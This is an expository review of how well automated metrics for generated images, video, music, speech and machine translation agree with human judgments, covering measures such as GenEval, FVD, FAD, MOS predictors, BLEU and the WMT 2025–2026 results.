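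The most relevant evidence comes from the nine newer models, which included FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. cFreD ordered 24 of the 36 pairs correctly (67%), compared with 17 for CLIPScore (47%) and 29 for each of three reward models (81%). The squared correlation of 0.33 is equivalent to a correlation of −0.57, which has the expected sign because lower cFreD is better. With only nine models, however, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The human rankings also came from a public leaderboard whose voters didn't judge the COCO images that Koo and colleagues scored. cFreD may improve on CLIPScore, but these tests don't establish by how much.

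### Asking questions about the image

Question-answering metrics check details that a single embedding tends to lose. In the example below, a generator is given "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", a prompt from Kamath and colleagues, but draws only two pigs. The prompt contains five basic requirements, each of which can become a question. The probabilities are invented.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the image | Probability given to the correct answer |
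|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show pigs? | Yes | Yes | 0.98 |
| How many pigs are there? | Three | Two | 0.10 |
| Are the pigs pink? | Yes | Yes | 0.97 |
| Does the image show a sheep? | Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
| Are the pigs jumping over the sheep? | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

TIFA would score this image 4/5 = 0.80. But because a language model writes TIFA's questions, they may leave out part of a complicated prompt.

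VQAScore would instead use a single question, "Does this image show three pink pigs jumping over a sheep?" The score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes", so it reflects the model's uncertainty, but a low score doesn't show which requirement the image failed.

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced, combines the two approaches. It uses a template to write one question per requirement and keeps the probability of each correct answer. The ordinary average of the five probabilities is 0.79. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is lower, at 0.61, because one very small probability pulls down the whole product. The geometric mean therefore suits a prompt for which an output fails if any part is wrong.

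GenEval uses an object detector instead. For "a photo of a brown dog and a black cat", the detector must first find a dog and a cat. The program then crops the image around each animal, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose the best colour for that animal. The image passes only if both animals are present and both colours are right. CLIP is more useful here than in CLIPScore because it processes one object at a time and doesn't have to match colours to animals. For counting prompts, the program counts the detected objects, and for position prompts, it compares the centres of their bounding boxes.

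GenEval works only for prompts that fit its templates. Its 553 prompts cover 80 types of object, counts from two to four and four relative positions, but no actions such as jumping. Ghosh and colleagues found that the object detector could merge overlapping objects and had trouble with clip art, and that holes in an object could cause errors in the colour check.

These methods agree with people much better than CLIPScore does. Marjit and colleagues compared CLIPScore and VQAScore with their own evaluator, DynEval-4B, which writes and answers questions about both adherence and visual faults. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of single images:

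| Human-rated collection | CLIPScore | VQAScore | DynEval-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalMuse | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| GenAI-Bench | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| TIFA | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| RichHF | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GenEval | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| EvalMi | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| T2I-Eval-Bench | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

VQAScore beat CLIPScore on every collection, but its correlations with human ratings were only 0.33 to 0.70, so it still often disagreed with people. DynEval-4B scored higher still. It was trained on the answers of a much larger vision-language model, not on human ratings, so its results don't simply come from imitating the raters in these collections.

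Kamath and colleagues measured agreement on their own prompts as the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This was 91.6% for TIFA, 92.4% for VQAScore and 94.5% for Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean. These figures are high partly because the test mixed prompts with three to ten requirements and models from 2022 to 2025. Many comparisons were therefore between an easy prompt and a hard one, or a strong model and a weak one, which is easier than choosing between two images for the same prompt.

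Developers often need to choose among images generated from the same prompt, and VQAScore can help. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (2024) used it to pick the best of three to nine images for each prompt. This improved human ratings two to three times as much as picking with the reward models PickScore or ImageReward.

A higher VQAScore doesn't always mean a visible improvement, though. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks each image against a list of the prompt's requirements, then edits or regenerates the image if it fails any of them. On 200 varied prompts, the system raised the average VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896. Volunteers compared its images with those from a single attempt by the same generator, and preferred the system's images on adherence 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference wasn't statistically significant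 after correction for multiple comparisons.

### How these metrics age

A metric's agreement with people can decline even if its code never changes, because the images it scores change. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval on images from two generators of the time and on pictures retrieved from the web. GenEval agreed with people on 83% of the images, and on 91% of those where all five raters agreed. Developers later used it to evaluate much newer models.

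Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight generators. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided. Including a second round with more detailed versions of the prompts, the study collected 23,226 judgments. These are the results for the original prompts:

| Image model | GenEval score (%) | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
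| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgments for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini, an error much larger than the two- or three-point gains over earlier models that papers often report. A change in raters' standards over time can't explain the difference, since the same study collected the human judgments for all eight models.

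Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to changes in what generated images look like. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, and newer images may differ from these in ways that cause errors. The gap could also grow without such changes. Suppose GenEval always fails 15% of correct images and passes 10% of incorrect ones. If 42.5% of a model's images are correct, it would score about 42%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If 93.1% are correct, it would score about 80%, because GenEval would wrongly fail far more images than it wrongly passed.

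However, GenEval's errors depend on which generator made the images, as well as on how often that generator is right. People gave Gemini and Qwen-Image almost the same score, but GenEval scored Gemini six points lower, so it must have rejected more of Gemini's correct images.

The rankings were less affected than the scores. GenEval put 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did. Two of its three mistakes involved Gemini, which people ranked first and GenEval ranked third.

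GenEval's ranking of the best models had become almost meaningless. With more detailed prompts, people judged 94.8% to 96.7% of the images from the four highest-rated models correct, and chance could explain much of that narrow range. GenEval's scores for the same models ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%. A developer could easily have mistaken this wider spread for a real difference in ability, even though all four models had nearly solved the test.

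In May 2026, Mun and colleagues found further signs that GenEval rejects correct images. GenEval had rejected 227 of their system's images. They gave all of these to GPT-5.5, which accepted 190 (84%), including 32 of the 36 from position prompts, 35 of the 41 from counting prompts and all 16 from two-object prompts. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, the system's GenEval score should have been about 98% instead of 90%.

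This audit used a model rather than people, so some of the accepted images may have been wrong. It also covered only one system and only images that GenEval had failed, so it can't show how often GenEval rejects correct images in general or how many incorrect ones it passes. Its findings are consistent with human results for other recent generators, which makes them more credible.

A metric that replaces the detector with a vision-language model can still become outdated. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version agreed well with people on images from generators older than itself, but less well on images from newer ones. This could be because the newer images look unfamiliar, but newer generators may also make subtler mistakes that are harder for any evaluator to spot.

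Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because a narrow question such as "how many pigs are there?" is easier to answer about an unfamiliar-looking image. Kamath and colleagues warn that the metric may still drift over a longer period. They recommend checking it regularly against new human judgments and using open models as evaluators, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model such as GPT-4o, making earlier scores impossible to reproduce.

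## How well do automated metrics track human judgment of video, music and speech?

A metric for video, music or speech has to detect faults within each moment and in how one moment follows another. The common metrics adapt the image methods: Fréchet distances between sets of real and generated samples, similarity scores between an output and its prompt, and networks trained on human ratings. Their rankings of very different systems often match human rankings, but they do much worse on single clips and on the best recent systems.

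### Why Fréchet Video Distance barely registers flicker

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula as FID to embeddings of short clips. These embeddings usually come from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in the Kinetics-400 video dataset. I3D processes many frames together, so FVD should in principle detect unnatural motion, but a network can often recognise an action from a single frame. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of playing the saxophone. No other action class contains a saxophone, so I3D could identify the action from the instrument rather than the musician's movements.

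One test of FVD used real videos damaged in two ways. In one version, every frame of a clip had the same distortion, such as a blur or a local stretch. In the other, each frame had a new random distortion of the same strength, so the clip also flickered. Frame quality measured by FID differed by at most 1.1% between the two versions on each of six datasets, which confirms that single frames were about equally damaged. Flicker raised FVD by only 3.6% on videos of faces, 35.7% on time-lapse skies and between 14% and 18% on the other four datasets.

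FVD has no natural scale, so these percentages alone don't prove that the penalty was too small. They also depend on how badly the frames were damaged. When Lee and Kim repeated the test with blur, flicker raised FVD by 41% at the mildest setting but only 7% at the harshest, where damage to single frames accounted for more of the score. Ge and colleagues provide more convincing evidence. They made one set of videos with steady distortion and another with severe flicker but slightly milder distortion of each frame. They argue that most people would prefer the steady videos, but FVD was slightly better for the flickering ones (310.5 versus 317.1).

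They also tested videos with no motion. They generated 16,384 clips with each of several models, froze every clip on its first frame and selected 2,048 frozen clips that gave a low FVD. For DIGAN trained on time-lapse skies, FVD was 157 for moving clips, 231 for randomly chosen frozen clips and 116 for the selected frozen clips, which therefore scored better than the moving ones. Selected frozen clips matched or beat moving ones in only two of ten combinations of model and dataset, both with sky videos, which contain less motion.

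Lee and Kim's method of splitting a Fréchet distance into directions helps explain the weak response to flicker. They first found the ten directions that contributed most to the distance between real videos and steadily distorted ones. These directions reflect appearance. They then found the ten that contributed most to the distance between the steadily distorted videos and the flickering ones, and measured how much of the distance between real and flickering videos lay along each group. VideoMAE-v2, the second network they tested, learned from unlabelled videos by reconstructing hidden parts of them.

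| Distortion and network | Share along appearance directions | Share along flicker directions |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, I3D | 66% | 27% |
| Blur, VideoMAE-v2 | 18% | 61% |
| Stretching, I3D | 65% | 50% |
| Stretching, VideoMAE-v2 | 28% | 55% |

The two groups of directions overlap, so a row can add up to more than 100%. With I3D, most of the distance came from damage to appearance, which the steadily distorted videos also had. Flicker accounted for more of the distance with VideoMAE-v2.

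Ge and colleagues traced most of the improvement to the way the network learned. Among networks trained on the same Kinetics-400 videos, those that learned by reconstruction made the distance much more sensitive to flicker than those that learned to name actions. The training videos also mattered. VideoMAE-v2 further trained on Something-Something-v2, where clips look alike and differ mainly in movement, was at least three times as sensitive as a version further trained on Kinetics. With the more sensitive version, selecting frozen sky clips from DIGAN barely improved the score. The distance was 175 for moving clips and 363 for the selected frozen ones.

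Artificial distortions may not resemble the errors of real generators, so Lee and Kim also tested 2,048 clips from ModelScope, a text-to-video model, using the directions from the blur test. With I3D, 29% of the distance from real videos lay along appearance directions and 15% along flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2, just under 10% lay along each. Flicker's share was therefore larger relative to appearance with VideoMAE-v2, as expected, but most of the difference between ModelScope's clips and real ones probably had little to do with either kind of distortion.

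FVD's weakness matters more for long videos, where motion has more time to go wrong. DIGAN was trained on 16-frame clips, and when it generated longer videos, a repeating diagonal pattern appeared in the skies. FVD still improved, from 155.6 for the first 16 frames to 141.8 for frames 128 to 144. When the distance was computed with the motion-sensitive VideoMAE-v2 instead, it worsened from 133.4 to 150.6.

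Developers still use FVD. *GeoSCope* (2026), which describes a generator of driving videos, measures how quickly quality declines by dividing each video into two-second chunks and calculating how much FVD rises per chunk. DIGAN's result shows how such a measure could miss a decline in motion. Another driving-video paper, *MAD* (2026), reports that FID and FVD don't strictly follow human preference in this field. Its method had a worse FVD than the model it started from, so its developers had a reason to discount the metric. But the two metrics also conflicted in their results, where ordinary fine-tuning on driving videos improved FID and worsened FVD for both model sizes they tested.

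### Scoring video one dimension at a time

A developer can't tell from a single distance whether a video has blurred frames, jerky motion or the wrong subject. Benchmark suites such as VBench, EvalCrafter and FETV therefore report separate scores for qualities like motion smoothness, consistency over time and prompt adherence. *VideoCanvas* (2025) used this approach alongside FVD and a user study.

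Some of these scores are image metrics applied frame by frame. VBench's imaging-quality score, for example, is the average of the ratings that a still-image network gives each frame. Shuffling the frames wouldn't change the average, so the score can't detect bad motion.

Other scores compare neighbouring frames. VideoCanvas measures coherence by the similarity of these frames' CLIP embeddings, which detects sudden changes but gives a frozen video a perfect score. It therefore also reports "dynamic degree", which measures how much movement a video contains. Developers need to consider both because a model can raise its coherence score by making everything move less.

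Physical plausibility is harder to measure with a formula. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes a Fréchet distance for motion that tracks points across frames and compares their velocities and accelerations with those in real videos. This should help detect jerky movement, but it could miss a cup that slides smoothly through a table at an ordinary velocity. The survey also describes researchers using vision-language models to judge whether events are physically consistent.

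Scoring each dimension of quality separately makes a bad score easier to interpret, but doesn't guarantee that each score matches human judgment. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) reviews earlier work on distances and benchmark suites and concludes that automatic video metrics correlate weakly with human judgment. That conclusion could hide large differences between dimensions, since a suite might measure prompt adherence well and physics badly.

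A fair test would compare each metric with human ratings of the same aspect of the output. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026) collected such ratings for videos of people. In a controlled laboratory, 33 trained participants separately rated frame quality, motion quality and how well each video matched its prompt. A flicker metric could then be compared with the motion ratings alone, without being penalised for ignoring an ugly background.

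### Fréchet Audio Distance and the choice of reference music

Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) compares the embeddings of generated and real audio. Researchers originally developed it to test software that cleans up music recordings. They usually calculated it with VGGish, a network trained to classify sounds. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes FAD as the default automatic metric for generated music for most of the field's recent history.

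*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) tested FAD on seven open music generators. Crowd workers compared 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each pair of generators, and chose the better clip separately for fidelity and musicality. FAD's Kendall correlation with the overall human ranking was only 0.14, meaning the two rankings agreed on the order of 12 of the 21 pairs of generators. Computing FAD with CLAP, a network trained to match sounds with descriptions, instead of VGGish gave the same correlation.

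Huang and colleagues proposed an alternative, the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD, unrelated to the driving-video method). It uses embeddings from MERT, a network trained on unlabelled music. MAD groups the embeddings into clusters rather than fitting bell curves to them, then compares how often real and generated clips fall into each cluster. It ordered 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, a correlation of 0.62. All four errors involved Stable Audio Open, which MAD ranked first and people ranked fifth.

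MAD's correlation had a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper calls it statistically significant. The last four generators had similar human scores, so another group of listeners might have ranked them differently. The study is good evidence that FAD can rank music generators badly, but its evidence that MAD will rank new ones well is weaker.

Another part of the study shows more clearly how much the embedding matters. Huang and colleagues damaged music in increasing amounts and checked whether metrics put the versions in the right order. All the networks detected added noise perfectly when combined with MAUVE or recall. Changing the pitch and timing of notes was a harder test, as a network that learned to name sounds can recognise a piano even when it plays the wrong notes. The average correlation with the true order was 0.53 for VGGish and 0.51 for CLAP,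 compared with 0.75 for MERT and 0.98 for embeddings from MusicGen, a music generator.

Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about FAD in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*. They generated 500 clips with each of 12 models, including the commercial systems Suno and Udio. More than 2,500 people made 15,600 comparisons of ten-second clips, half by preference and half by how well the music matched its description. FAD agreed best with preferences when it used a version of CLAP trained on music. Calculated from the published scores, the Spearman correlation between the human and FAD rankings is about 0.85 with that network and 0.48 with VGGish. With VGGish, FAD ranked Suno v3.5, the listeners' favourite, seventh.

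The commercial systems were far ahead of most others, which made the ranking easier. Without them, the correlation for music-trained CLAP falls to about 0.70 over nine models. This is still much higher than CLAP's result in Huang and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different generators, prompts and reference music, so it is unclear which difference caused the gap.

The choice of reference music can reverse FAD's agreement with people. *InvFlowFD* (2026) collected 400 comparisons from eight listeners of music damaged in several ways. For one subtle kind of damage, made by cutting out part of a track and pasting it elsewhere, FAD's correlation with listeners was 0.43 when the reference set was MusicCaps and −0.87 when it was FMA-Pop. The sample was small, but with FMA-Pop, FAD tended to give better scores to the clips that listeners thought sounded worse.

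Generated music can also surpass a good reference set in quality. In a study by Grötschla and colleagues, listeners preferred Suno's and Udio's clips to the real tracks in the reference collection. FAD penalizes any systematic difference from those tracks, even one that listeners like.

The choice of metric still matters with newer metrics. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a learned scorer to select the best of four clips for each prompt. For three of four generators, FAD with CLAP and FAD with MERT disagreed on whether this selection improved the results. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting both, together with MAD.

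To score single clips, researchers now train networks on listeners' choices. Kim and colleagues tested six learned or prompted scorers on 1,340 pairs of clips from Music Arena, a public voting site. The scorers matched between 67% and 74% of the votes. Two of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs without seeing the votes, and matched 63% and 70%. The scorers may therefore be close to the highest agreement possible with such noisy votes, although 30 pairs are too few to establish that limit.

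### Whether a sound matches its prompt

CLAP learned from recordings and captions in much the same way that CLIP learned from pictures and captions. CLAPScore applies CLIPScore's formula to CLAP's audio and text embeddings, without multiplying by 2.5. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared CLAPScore with human ratings of 2,405 pairs of sounds and descriptions. The ratings came from the *RELATE* dataset (2025), in which an average of four listeners scored each match from 0 to 10. Some of the sounds were real recordings, and the rest came from four generators. CLAPScore's Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.28 for each of two versions of CLAP.

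Noise in the ratings explains only part of this poor result. When Takano and colleagues trained CLAP further on 1,925 rated pairs, its correlation with the same test ratings rose to 0.46. But the training and test pairs came from the same dataset, so the test doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to other generators. In November 2026, *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* noted that nobody had yet tested the publicly available predictors of audio-text match on generators outside their training data.

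CLAPScore does better at comparing whole systems. In Grötschla and colleagues' study, versions of CLAP trained on music correlated strongly with people's judgments of how well the 12 models followed their prompts. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between CLAPScore and their human ranking, but their listeners weren't shown the prompts, so this isn't evidence against CLAPScore.

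Like CLIPScore, CLAPScore is unreliable for choosing between two reasonable descriptions. In *SonicCaps* (2026), 25 people rated competing captions for recordings, and the differences in their ratings were almost uncorrelated with the differences in CLAP similarity (−0.07).

### How well speech predictors transfer

Speech researchers usually report mean opinion scores (MOS), which average listeners' ratings on a five-point scale. The scores depend on the listeners, the instructions and the other clips in the test, so a 4.2 in one paper isn't necessarily better than a 4.0 in another. In *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), listeners gave real recordings an average of only 3.70, below the scores that many papers report for synthetic voices.

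Networks such as UTMOS and NISQA learn to predict these ratings from the sound alone. Their developers train them on clips that listeners have already rated, which makes each network dependent on the kinds of speech in its training data. Trokunov, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyMOS*, tested eight predictors on 6,900 clips of English speech that software had cleaned up and 4,355 clips of Russian speech, mostly synthetic. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of single clips:

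| Predictor | Cleaned-up English speech | Mostly synthetic Russian speech |
|---|---|---|
| WhiSQA | 0.773 | 0.466 |
| Distill-MOS | 0.748 | 0.613 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.748 | 0.555 |
| XLS-R-SQA | 0.745 | 0.473 |
| MOSNet | 0.110 | −0.209 |
| NISQA | −0.027 | 0.226 |
| DNSMOS | −0.041 | 0.056 |
| HuBERT-MOS | −0.002 | −0.009 |

WhiSQA was the best predictor on the English clips but only fourth on the Russian ones. The test changed the language and the type of speech together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The Russian ratings were also noisier, with a median of three ratings per clip. Noise lowers the highest correlation any predictor could reach, but it can't alone explain why the ranking changed.

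Trokunov and colleagues trained a new predictor, ProxyMOS, on the combined scores of four existing ones. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.636 on single Russian clips, and 0.95 when they averaged the clips from each of 38 sources, such as a particular speech generator or audio codec. The higher figure may partly reflect the wide range of quality among the sources, some of which people rated below 2. ProxyMOS couldn't separate the five best sources, although their human ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.45. It also tracked sound quality better than intonation, so it could easily give a high score to a clear voice that stresses the wrong words.

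Other work also suggests that predictors transfer unreliably. *Layer-wise Analysis for Quality of Multilingual Synthesized Speech* (2025) found high correlations for some new languages, but no predictor it tested was consistent across all of them. *SA-SSL-MOS* (2026) found that first training on a much larger dataset improved results on unfamiliar speech. Its developers suspect that earlier strong results on a competition's test set came partly from overfitting and from similarities between the training and test systems.

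Minixhofer and colleagues avoided training on ratings altogether. Their metric, TTSDS2, compares synthetic speech with real speech and with noise, using separate embeddings for features such as pitch, speaker identity and intelligibility. For each feature, the score is:

score = 100 × distance to noise/(distance to real speech + distance to noise)

A TTSDS2 score above 50 means the synthetic speech is closer to real speech than to noise. To test the metric, 200 listeners gave more than 11,000 ratings to 20 open systems released between 2022 and 2024. The systems imitated speakers from clean audiobooks, noisy recordings, online videos and children's conversations. TTSDS2 was the only one of 16 metrics whose Spearman correlation with listeners' ratings exceeded 0.50 for every type of speech and every question listeners answered, with an average of 0.67. Its developers ran the comparison, but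 they chose its features before calculating any correlations with the ratings, which reduces the risk that they tuned it to the test.

### Whether listeners can still identify synthetic voices

How well metrics track human judgment depends partly on what listeners are asked. In Minixhofer and colleagues' test, real speech had a higher mean opinion score than the best synthetic system, 3.70 versus 3.41. But when listeners compared synthetic and real clips directly, there was no clear difference between real speech and one system, Vevo, which scored 0.08 points higher with a margin of error of 0.18.

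In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) recruited 135 American English speakers for a series of tests. In one, listeners judged whether single clips of expressive conversational speech were human or synthetic. They judged real recordings to be human 70.7% of the time, and clips from the commercial systems PlayHT and ElevenLabs about as often, at 71.5% and 69.9%. The rates for the five open systems ranged from 30.5% to 50.3%.

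The same study included a quality test called MUSHRA, scored from 0 to 100. The open system XTTS scored 76.6, slightly above real speech at 74.8, yet listeners judged its clips to be human only 41.8% of the time. People can like the sound of a voice and still recognise it as synthetic, so a claim of "human-level" speech based on quality ratings doesn't establish that listeners would mistake the voice for a person.

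Asonitis and colleagues' listeners hardly agreed on which clips from commercial voices they preferred, but listeners can still detect synthetic speech in more demanding recordings. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) asked three annotators to pick the real clip from pairs that included meetings, emotional speech and air traffic control. The annotators relied on background voices, radio beeps and the steadier pace of the synthetic speech. The background sounds identify the real recording without showing any fault in the synthetic voice, so a test of the voice alone would need to control for them.

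### Time and the supply of human ratings

As with images, the choice of embedding largely determines which faults a metric can detect. The distance formula is not specific to pictures or sound, but the video network I3D responds weakly to flicker and the audio network VGGish to wrong notes. Any replacement network therefore needs testing on the faults that matter for the task.

Unlike a still image, a clip can vary in quality over time. Many metrics average their measurements over the whole clip, so one bad second in a 30-second song may barely change the average even if it ruins the song for a listener. Human tests can also miss faults that only show over a longer stretch. Grötschla and colleagues used ten-second clips and, for systems that produced longer tracks, chose the segment with the highest average energy. Their results show which short passages people prefer, but not whether a whole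 song has a satisfying structure.

Rating long clips also takes longer, which limits the data for training and testing metrics. Kim and colleagues combined four public collections of music ratings to get 17,554 training pairs, while Takano and colleagues had fewer than 2,000 rated sounds. Trokunov and colleagues trained ProxyMOS on 807,000 clips labeled with other predictors' scores, but those labels can pass on the predictors' mistakes. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends that papers on speech synthesis include a listening test unless they can justify leaving it out.

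## How well do automated metrics track human judgment of text?

Most of the evidence on text metrics comes from machine translation and the annual WMT competition. The best metrics now rank whole translation systems much as people do, but they are less reliable on single passages. Similarity to a reference text is a poor guide to the quality of open-ended answers.

### Three generations of metrics

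Suppose a German sentence says that a storm has moved a meeting to Friday, and the reference translation is "The meeting was put off until Friday because of the storm." BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts how much of a translation's wording also appears in the reference:

BLEU = 100 × penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares for runs of two, three and four words. The penalty lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the reference. It is exp(1 − r/c) for a reference of r words and a shorter translation of c words, and 1 otherwise. The table ignores capital letters and punctuation:

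| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was put off until Monday because of the storm | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 70 |
| The meeting was postponed to Friday because of the storm | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 48 |
| The storm forced them to postpone the meeting to Friday | 5/10 | 2/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0 |

The translation with the wrong day gets the highest score. The last one is a good paraphrase but scores zero, because it shares no three-word run with the reference and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Developers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, so zeros are rare, but BLEU still scores translations higher when they happen to use the reference's wording. A related metric, chrF, counts runs of characters, so it gives partial credit for different forms of the same word.

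BERTScore compares embeddings of words in context. It finds the closest match in the reference for each word of the translation and averages the similarities to get P, then does the same in the other direction to get R. The score is 2PR/(P + R). Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, "postponed" has 0.8 with "put" and 0.7 with "off", and "to" has 0.8 with "until". The second translation then has a P of 0.96 and an R of 0.94, for a score of 0.95. This is a much smaller penalty for rewording than BLEU's. But days of the week occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings are close. If "Monday" and "Friday" have a similarity of 0.9, the wrong translation scores 0.99, which is still higher than the reworded one.

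Third-generation metrics are trained on human ratings of translations. COMET-22 combines embeddings of the source, the translation and the reference, and its training data included WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For MetricX-25, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues adapted the open language model Gemma 3, training it first on overall ratings, then on a mixture of these and scores based on marked errors (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*).

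The error-based scheme generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. An expert would probably call "Monday" a major error and find nothing wrong with the other two translations. A network that had learned this scheme well would give the three translations penalties of about 5, 0 and 0. Training on human ratings can make a metric penalize one wrong word more than many harmless differences in wording, but doesn't guarantee it.

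### What the 2025 competition found

WMT has changed its method of collecting human judgments several times. *FiRE* (2026) reports that annotators ranked five translations of each sentence from 2008 to 2016, and that WMT later turned to overall scores and error marking. A metric's agreement with people can therefore change between years even if the metric and the translations stay the same.

The 2025 competition tested 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. The organisers deliberately chose difficult source texts and used longer passages than before. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked errors and then placed each translation on a scale from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). The table gives average results for the 14 pairs that had reference translations. Whole systems are scored by soft pairwise accuracy, and single passages by pairwise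 accuracy with credit for correctly predicted ties:

| Evaluator | Type | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
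| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained on ratings | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Two deliberately limited metrics provide baselines for the last column. One used only the source text, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score. It was right only when people had rated the two translations equally, which happened in 19.3% of pairs, so random guesses that never predicted a tie would be right about 40% of the time. The other used only the translation and scored 0.494, slightly better than GPT-4.1, which also had the source. Even the best result, 0.558, would be a weak basis for choosing between two translations of one passage.

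Older metrics beat COMET and MetricX at both levels, which surprised the organisers because trained metrics had done better in recent years. Lavie and colleagues suggest possible causes, including harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy barely changed the results, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain them. Some translation systems had also been tuned to raise their scores on metrics like COMET, which made those scores less informative.

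Another possible cause is the choice of passages. To save effort, annotators scored only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This may have favoured metrics that respond to differences in wording, though Lavie and colleagues didn't test that.

Metrics also track human judgment less well when the reference translation is weaker. People ranked the reference translations alone in first place for five language pairs, but only around the middle for English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. The system-level scores of BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 were 0.15 to 0.16 lower on those three pairs than on the other five, while COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower. When a system's translation is better than the reference, an overlap metric penalises the improvements as well as the mistakes.

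### What changed in 2026

For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs, eight of them high priority. Evaluators had to mark errors, predict quality scores and identify error-free translations. The references were either machine translations edited by people or translations generated and selected automatically, whereas professionals had translated the 2025 references from scratch.

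*In the Blind* (2026) describes automatically built references that also competed as a translation system. They ranked 13th of 44 systems when human scores were averaged over passages, and 20th when the scores were averaged within documents first. Several systems therefore scored higher than the references on either calculation. Overlap metrics had struggled in this situation in 2025.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces official results for the eight priority pairs. The single-passage figures are correlations between differences in the evaluator's scores and differences in human scores, so they aren't comparable with those from 2025:

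| Evaluator | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (prompted judge) | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

Prompted judges now led at both levels, but chrF was only 0.034 behind the best of them at ranking whole systems. The change on single passages could come from better language models, the new references or the new statistic. Tencent's own evaluator, TransRubric, used the same Gemini model and averaged 0.832 over the two columns, but Gemini alone averaged 0.830, and the gap is too small to establish that TransRubric is better.

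People also find single passages hard to judge. In a separate test, Tencent asked ten annotators to score three translations of each of 217 texts. On average, the annotators agreed with the reference verdicts on 54.7% of pairs of translations, even though experts had produced those verdicts by revising the same annotators' scores. Some of the metrics' apparent errors on single passages therefore probably come from noise in the human ratings.

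### How large a BLEU gap has to be

Translation researchers have often treated a gain of two BLEU points as a noticeable improvement. WMT's organisers tested this by checking whether human scores differed significantly between each pair of systems, then fitting a curve to find the BLEU gap at which a significant difference in human scores became 80% likely.

In the 2024 data, the threshold was 5.4 points for English–German, 11 for English–Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese–Chinese. The English–Spanish figure is especially uncertain, because the curve's precision ranged from 0% to 100% when the organisers left out one system at a time. Lavie and colleagues pooled 14 language pairs in 2025 and found a more stable threshold of 3.0 points, though no single threshold can suit every language pair.

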